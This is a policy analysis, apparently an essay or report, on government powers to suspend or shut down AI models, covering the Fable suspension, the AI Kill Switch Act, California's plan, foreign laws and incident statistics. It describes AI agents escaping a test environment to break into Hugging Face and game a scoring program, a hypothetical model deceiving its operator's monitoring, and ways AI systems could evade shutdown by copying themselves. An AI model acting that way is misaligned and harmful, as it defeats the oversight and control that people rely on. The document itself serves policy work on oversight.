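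The government could have taken the milder step of giving Anthropic a week to block the technique and suspending the model only if it failed. According to Sacks, it did ask first, and one official said staff had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic was overconfident and dismissed the problem as isolated. If so, officials had some reason to distrust a promise to fix it. But 90 minutes, though long enough to switch a model off, is nowhere near enough time to train and test a new filter. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no standard way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate remedies, which leaves officials with blunt tools.

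No court ruled on the suspension. Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm that represented the company. A government can usually expect a suspension of a few weeks to end before a court rules on it. Export-control law also exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies, so a customer would have struggled to win.

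The argument that the order worked is based on how quickly it took effect and how it ended. Officials acted on a warning, with no reported attack, and the models were offline a little over a day after Jassy's call. The controls lasted 18 days, whereas detention at Guantánamo has lasted more than twenty years. The government got better safeguards and earlier access to future models, and nobody went to prison. The order is also a counterexample to the pattern after 11 September 2001, when governments took drastic steps only after the catastrophe. However, it was unusually easy to enforce, because one company held every copy of the models on machines it controlled and obeyed the same evening.

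On the public evidence, the suspension looks more like a false alarm than a threat averted. It did little harm compared with false alarms in the history of counterterrorism, mainly because the government could reverse it. It ended through a private negotiation, and neither the reasons for imposing it nor the terms for lifting it were clear to outsiders. Foreign governments noticed how easily Washington could cut them off. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis says the order may have reflected either a legitimate concern or a disproportionate response, but rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

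### GPT-5.6 and Executive Order 14409

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. But it said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

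On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to protect government systems from AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on security (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

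The White House relied on that clause when reporters asked whether it had cleared GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A week earlier, Lutnick had announced Fable's return, saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported.

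Both statements can be literally true, since Fable was under an order and GPT-5.6 was not. But OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's best product overnight, so it had good reason to agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as involuntary licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion and adds that the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but would not make it public.

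Informal pressure of this kind is harder to control than a formal order. Just Security expects that courts would quickly block a mandatory approval system with no statute behind it. But a company that has agreed to a request has nothing to challenge in court, and neither do its customers. A request also needs no trigger, published reasons or end date. The delay was short and may have been sensible, since GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks later. But a two-week limited release did not prevent that incident, which happened during OpenAI's own testing, and the value of a request depends on what testers do with the extra time.

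NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the same section of the order sets up a government benchmark for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If officials published the benchmark and consistently followed it, they would have the standard that was missing in June.

### Two courts and one AI company

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached the courts. The Pentagon wanted a contract to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given an American business. The label bars the armed forces from using the models and contractors from using them on Pentagon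 work.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

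The two rulings addressed different questions. In a retaliation case, judges can examine why officials acted by looking at what they wrote and said. Ruling on a security claim would require judges to second-guess a forecast of danger, which they have been reluctant to do since *Korematsu*. An AI company that wants to overturn an emergency order may therefore have a better chance if it challenges the government's motives or legal authority than if it argues that its model is safe.

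The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to any other AI company that sells to the government, because every developer can influence the models it builds and updates. It does not explain why Anthropic is a greater risk than the others, except that Anthropic had asked for limits on how the Pentagon used its product.

### Other laws the government could use

Emergency sanctions are the nearest alternative to export controls. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, and sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services. A president might use it to stop foreigners from using a model. According to Harvard Law Review, this would be legally shakier than the June order, because IEEPA forbids controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The existing emergency over foreign threats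 to information technology would not help much, because it was designed to keep out dangerous imports. IEEPA also gives the president no obvious way to stop an American company from serving American users.

The Defense Production Act is better suited to increasing the supply of something than to stopping it. It supported the 2023 reporting duty, and it lets the government put defence orders first and pay for new capacity. President Trump issued two determinations under it in April 2026, on grid equipment and large energy projects (Sofi, 2026, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*). The Act also lets a president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. A government lawyer might argue that this power covers the computers a dangerous model runs on, but that would be a new and doubtful use of the Act.

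Criminal law mostly applies after a crime has been committed. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This may deter some of those people, but it would not stop a system that had escaped its operators' control.

A court could issue an injunction against an American company whatever the nationality of its users. If the government shows that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side. The order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Of the existing tools, this comes closest to a good emergency power, because a judge reviews the evidence and the order has an end date. Its weakness is that being dangerous is not in itself illegal, so the government must first identify a law that the defendant is breaking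 or about to break. It must also identify a person or company that can carry out the order.

These gaps also exist outside the United States. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and similar instruments from America, Europe and Asia. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. In cases where someone could have stopped it, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic and social harms, but mostly technical for AI agents. The classification is rough, but it suggests that new legal powers alone would do little about AI agents, the systems that worry people most.

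### Why officials could not simply cut the power

People often assume that if all else failed, the authorities could switch off the electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a study from Brown University, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this fast enough. They place it last in a series of six steps:

| Step | Who acts | How it could fail |
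|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it |
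| Force network firms to cut it off | Internet and data-centre companies | One connection remains open |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup generators keep the building running |

The June suspension went no further than the third step, and it succeeded because Anthropic controlled every copy. Colgan and colleagues imagine a case in which the original developer has no control over an adapted version of its model and cannot turn it off. A medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks the model breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

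If the firm and the data centre would not act, the government would have to go to court, and the system might copy itself elsewhere before a judge ruled. Electricity law does not provide a faster route. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not anticipate an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or the possibility that something happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away.

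A lawful order might still fail. Officials would first have to find the right building among the many that can run a model. In two recent incidents, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

Colgan and colleagues limit their claim to moderately dangerous systems on identifiable hardware. They accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if a system threatened civilisation. Cutting the power would probably be useless against a system that could move to new machines faster than people could detect it. A faster legal way to cut the power would therefore matter only in a fairly narrow range of cases, but the hacking example is one of them, and it is less far-fetched after the Hugging Face break-in. The study finds that current policy proposals would not provide such a method, because they concentrate on who should decide to stop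 an AI system and do not specify how anyone would carry out the decision.

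## Proposed powers to shut down AI systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced when AI agents left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Perez recounts that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Hugging Face detected the attack and shut it down before it knew who was responsible. It took OpenAI another four days to work out that the attackers were its own agents. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), the agents also got into at least four other services, and a person who did the same would have committed a felony.

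OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House of Representatives. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to that incident and to the June suspension of Anthropic's models, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". California's governor, other members of Congress and Anthropic have since made their own proposals for shutdown powers.

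The general idea is popular. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Asked in April whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, President Trump answered that "there should be" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). Neither the poll nor Trump's answer covers who should control the switch or what should have to happen before anyone uses it.

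### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order them to use it.

The law would cover companies that run an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing, at current cloud prices, and that offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. As computing gets cheaper, equally dangerous systems would gradually fall below the $100 million line, but the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year, which is quicker than waiting for Congress to amend them.

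Each company would need to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off all its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated responses, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

The government's own power depends on a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

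1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario" and gives examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights.

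None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses.

After determining that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. All three work for the president, so nobody outside the administration has to agree. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. Officials then check compliance, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

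A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of the order. It apparently need not wait for the Secretary's reply, so it could file on the first day and ask the court to suspend the order. But the bill sets no deadline for the court and does not specify how strong the Secretary's evidence must be.

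An order could require a company to suspend a particular person's account, but the bill gives users no right to appeal. It also exempts from freedom-of-information laws any non-public information that companies submit, so someone who lost access might never learn why.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company that barely met the revenue condition, $20 million is nearly fifteen days' revenue from the system, compared with about 15% of one day's revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year. The largest companies could afford to disobey for a while, although the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order against them.

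### Testing the trigger

The bill's sponsors say it addresses both the Hugging Face break-in and the problem that led to the June suspension, but it probably would not clearly have applied to either. The posted text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the drafters may not have had that case in mind.

| Situation | Could the Secretary order a shutdown? |
|---|---|
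| A model in public use resists a shutdown instruction, and nobody is hurt | Yes |
| A customer-service agent hides a mistake from its monitor | Yes, on a literal reading, though a full shutdown would hardly be proportionate |
| Testers find that a model can guide a novice through making a virus | Probably not |
| A thief copies a dangerous model's weights but has not used them | No |
| Researchers find a way around a public model's safeguards, as with Fable 5 | Probably not |
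| Agents escape from a company's own test, as in the Hugging Face case | Unclear |

The main gap comes from the words "has occurred". The government must wait until a covered incident has taken place, however strong the evidence that one is about to happen. This is a stricter test than either reading of "imminent". The bill mentions evidence of a "credible risk" elsewhere, but only in the part about what companies should be able to do, so such evidence does not entitle the Secretary to order anything.

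A supporter could reply that three of the four incidents require no harm, so they can serve as warnings. If a model disables its monitoring, officials do not have to wait for it to do something worse. In this respect the bill is better than California's SB 53, where most reporting triggers require harm first.

That reply works for AI systems that misbehave but is much weaker for systems that people misuse. A model that follows a user's instructions to help design a pathogen is not resisting control or concealing its behavior, and the second kind of incident arises only after ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A government lawyer could argue that this is a loss of control because the developer never intended the model to pursue the user's goal. That argument stretches the phrase a long way, and it would be a bad idea to wait until an emergency to find out whether judges accept it.

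The same phrase is also too broad. Developers regularly discover that a model has learned something they did not intend, such as flattering users because flattery earned good ratings in training. Under a literal reading of the phrase, that is a goal the developer did not intend, and the company would have to report it within 15 days. The reports would soon give the Secretary a past incident to cite against almost any large AI company, and the bill does not require the incident to be recent. The proportionality requirement would then be the only real limit, and the Secretary would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

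Whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face case depends largely on its exception for testing. OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of a structured test. The government could answer that the test did not extend beyond the test environment, and that attacking another company's systems was plainly outside it. The government's argument seems better, since the exception presumably exists to let companies look for dangerous behaviour without fear of a shutdown. Outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, which would fit the bill's definition of an unintended goal.

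Even if the government won that argument, it might lose on another definition. The bill covers a company that earns $500 million from "such technology" and offers it to others. A model still in development has no revenue or outside users. A court might treat all of a company's models as one technology, but if it looked at each model separately, the most advanced systems would be exempt until after their release.

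Congress could fix much of this with two changes to the text. It could limit the testing exception to events that stay inside the test environment, and it could let the Secretary act when an incident "is occurring or is about to occur". Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a general emergency law, uses those words alongside "has occurred". The second change would make false alarms more likely, so it would suit a short pause better than an open-ended shutdown.

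### How an order would end

The AI Kill Switch Act contains no clause on how long an order lasts or how a company gets it lifted. If the Secretary refused to reconsider and the court upheld the order, a shutdown could in principle last indefinitely.

Aviation regulators have a better method. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every aircraft of the type before anyone had established the cause. It set no date for their return. In November 2020 it lifted the order and listed the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Perez describes the sequence as detection, halt, investigation, repair and conditional return. AI law has no comparable procedure, and in June Anthropic and the government had to work out the terms of return as they went along.

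Setting a condition for a system's return to service works well when engineers can fix the defect and inspectors can check the fix. It works less well when nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, because officials could keep asking for more evidence. A time limit would help in that case, for example by making an order lapse after 14 days unless the Secretary published reasons for renewing it. Under the bill, an order stays in force if the Secretary does nothing.

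A time limit on a shutdown is not enough if officials can order another one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. A federal judge blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later held that this did not violate the judge's ruling, which had covered only the first order. Perez cites an estimate that the episode eliminated about 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast.

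An AI company that won in court could likewise face a second order over the same incident, since the bill does not prevent one. The judge's objection to treating every rig alike would also apply if a government suspended all frontier models because of a problem with one.

### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every modified version under their control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

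In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Newsom returned to the idea (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave officials until 16 November to advise on several changes to the law. These included a kill switch for frontier models, which independent organisations would regularly check, and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report, to include loss of control.

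The resulting plan goes further than requiring a shutdown switch. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing during training and after release, and have the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This cap would be a standing limit on research that would not require an emergency.

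The plan is not yet law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. The announcement does not define an emergency, so the legislature will have to do that. It will also have to decide whether a court must approve or review an order.

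The independent checks are the plan's best feature because a company's assurance that it can shut down a model is worth little if nobody has tested it. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, recommends live drills that record how long a shutdown takes and which other services fail as a result. California could require such drills without using its emergency power, and the drills would not restrict anyone's liberty.

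A state shutdown order would affect people far outside California. According to the governor's September order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are Californian, and stopping a dangerous model only for one state's residents would do little good. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost. But that law applied only to sales within California, so an order to switch off a model worldwide would be harder to defend in court.

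### Asking a judge first

Anthropic proposed a very different procedure in a confidential bill it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that a clause overriding some state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

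The AI Kill Switch Act lets the government shut down an AI system first and hear the company's objections afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to go before a judge first. If Anthropic's rule had applied in June, the government would have had to defend its evidence about Fable's safeguards before taking the model offline, and judging by the public record, it would probably have lost. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its products harder to suspend, but the rule would also have protected millions of users from losing access over what looks like a false alarm.

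The draft could make it harder to shut down a system that was actually dangerous. Proving the danger would be a bigger problem than getting a quick ruling. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but the company holds most of the evidence, and judges have a poor record of assessing forecasts of danger. If they took "imminent" to mean near in time, the government could not act on a danger with no known date. The draft would therefore lead to fewer unnecessary shutdowns than Lieu and Moran's bill, but it would miss more real dangers. That seems the right choice for a long shutdown, but the wrong one for a pause of a day or two while experts examine a model.

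A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, lies between them. Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of it on 19 November. It would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it would allow action before harm has happened. Bureau of AI points out that the phrase is a standard of judgement with no measurable threshold.

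By October the AI Kill Switch Act had reached a House subcommittee and had one cosponsor. Pending bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so supporters will probably need to reintroduce the bill.

### Stop powers in other countries

Perez found seven instruments with binding stop rules, but none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when a system may restart.

The European Union has the clearest power over frontier models. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's separate and better-known "stop" button provision, makers of high-risk systems must enable the person overseeing a system to halt it in a safe state, a term the Act does not define. No public authority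 may press the button.

In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may ask an AI developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the government can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could lawfully demand a shutdown from a company whose system has no such function.

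Perez finds that Vietnam divides the responsibilities most completely. Under a law in force since March 2026, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and state agencies can require a suspension when necessary. During a transition period of 12 to 18 months, the authorities can also ask for older systems to be stopped if they find a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. Chinese regulators can suspend an AI service if its provider refuses to correct violations, but Perez considers those rules a tool for controlling information.

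Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. Ministers could probably use the Civil Contingencies Act to order a company or data centre to stop, because emergency regulations under the Act can prohibit specified activities. Unlike the AI proposals, the Act requires that the need be urgent, that existing law be too slow or too weak, and that the measure be proportionate to the emergency. Ministers have never used the Act against a technology company, and they chose other laws even for COVID-19.

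| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Check on the decision | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | A covered incident "has occurred" | Secretary of Homeland Security | Appeals court, afterwards | None |
| California plan, as announced | An emergency | The state | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | European Commission | EU courts, afterwards | None |
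| Korean emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | Head of any central agency | Recipient may refuse for good cause | None |
| British Civil Contingencies Act | Emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur | Ministers | Parliament must approve within seven days; courts can quash | 30 days, though ministers can make new regulations |

The British Act is the oldest of these and the only one with a fixed end date. Parliament passed it before frontier models were a concern, as a general law for emergencies its drafters could not predict.

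### How people have stopped harmful AI systems so far

Perez's study of 1,213 incidents shows who has stopped AI systems in practice. Perez started with 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental. Two language models from rival companies separately classified the remaining incidents using questions fixed beforehand, and Perez resolved their disagreements under set rules.

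AI systems were interrupted in 241 cases. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of these, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Agencies or governments ordered 58 of the stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers carried out 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, which is what most people imagine when they hear "kill switch", accounted for only 32.

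In the other 972 incidents nobody stopped the system, though Perez judged that someone could have in 340 of them. People do not always use a stop switch when there is one. In February 2026 a man's shirt caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. Passengers walked past the marked stop button for more than twenty minutes, and the man died ten days later.

The remaining 632 cases lacked a way to stop the system. In 506 of them the gap was legal or institutional, and in 126 it was technical. These figures support new shutdown powers less strongly than they first appear to, because Perez counted deepfakes and similar fakes as legal gaps on the grounds that the victims mainly lacked a legal remedy. A reader who thought reliable detection was the real problem would classify many of them as technical. A power to shut down frontier models would also do little about deepfakes, which people can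 make with small programs on their own computers.

Technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases involving AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Half of those involved vehicles and only six involved software, so they provide little evidence about the kind of agents that attacked Hugging Face. Perez found only two systems in the whole collection that resisted being stopped. One was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the other was the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators' first attempts to correct it.

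The classification has other weaknesses. The two models agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which they had agreed and found that five needed correcting. The database also records things that went wrong, so a company that quietly stopped a system in time would rarely appear in it. The study is good evidence that institutions have done most of the stopping so far. It does not show how well a government order would work against a capable system that tried to evade it, because almost none of the incidents involved a system like that.

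### Objections to a shutdown power

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill names who would decide and lists the possible measures, but it is weak on when using them would be justified.

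Without a new law, though, the government would keep the ill-defined power it used in June, the subject of Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Even a flawed statute would improve on the letter Anthropic received then, because officials would have to identify an incident, report to Congress and defend the order in court. But under the AI Kill Switch Act, a president who found the new procedure inconvenient could still have the Commerce Department use export controls again. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only way to suspend an AI model.

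The power also risks becoming routine before any real emergency arrives. With a trigger as broad as "loss of control", officials would rarely need to issue an order. They could remind a company that it had reported an incident and ask it to delay its next release. The company would have good reason to agree, as OpenAI did when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6, and officials would not have to report an informal request to Congress. One remedy is to set a separate trigger for each measure, so that a harmless incident could justify an inspection or a brief slowdown but never a full shutdown. Requiring officials to disclose their requests would also help.

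The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a shutdown mechanism would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent, because anyone who gained control of it, whether a foreign spy or an AI system, could disable every service that relied on the model. The risk depends on who holds the controls. Lieu and Moran's bill leaves them with the company, which can already turn off its own servers, so the bill adds fairly little risk. A remote switch in a government office would be a much more attractive target.

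A sudden shutdown can also be dangerous when everyone involved means well. In July 2013, a locomotive caught fire on a crude oil train parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters followed railway instructions and shut off the engine, which had been supplying the air brakes. The driver had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them, so it rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Suddenly shutting down an AI model that helps run a hospital or a power grid could cause similar harm. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The emergency section does not repeat that requirement, although an order that blacked out a city would be hard to call proportionate.

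The last difficulty is that an order may not stop every part of an AI system. An AI agent usually consists of a model on one company's servers and a program on another's that sends the model's instructions to outside services. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received or switch to a different model. If the program's owner shuts it down, the model remains available to everyone else. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt such a system and finds that no law in force covers three of them: the servers, the chips and the power supply. Stopping the system at any of the six would not reverse the payments the agent had already made or the changes it had made to records.

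Companies are starting to sell tools for shutting down AI agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the passwords and other credentials an agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An operator can halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account. MuleSoft, which sells the tool, says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The tool can only block credentials that it manages.

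Controls built into AI chips would apply more widely. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, which the holder would have to renew periodically. If the authorities let the licence lapse, the chip would stop, whichever model it was running and whoever owned the building. This could stop even a copied model that its developer no longer controlled, if it ran on these chips. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down a newspaper's or a foreign hospital's computers that used the chips, and so could anyone who stole the means of issuing licences.
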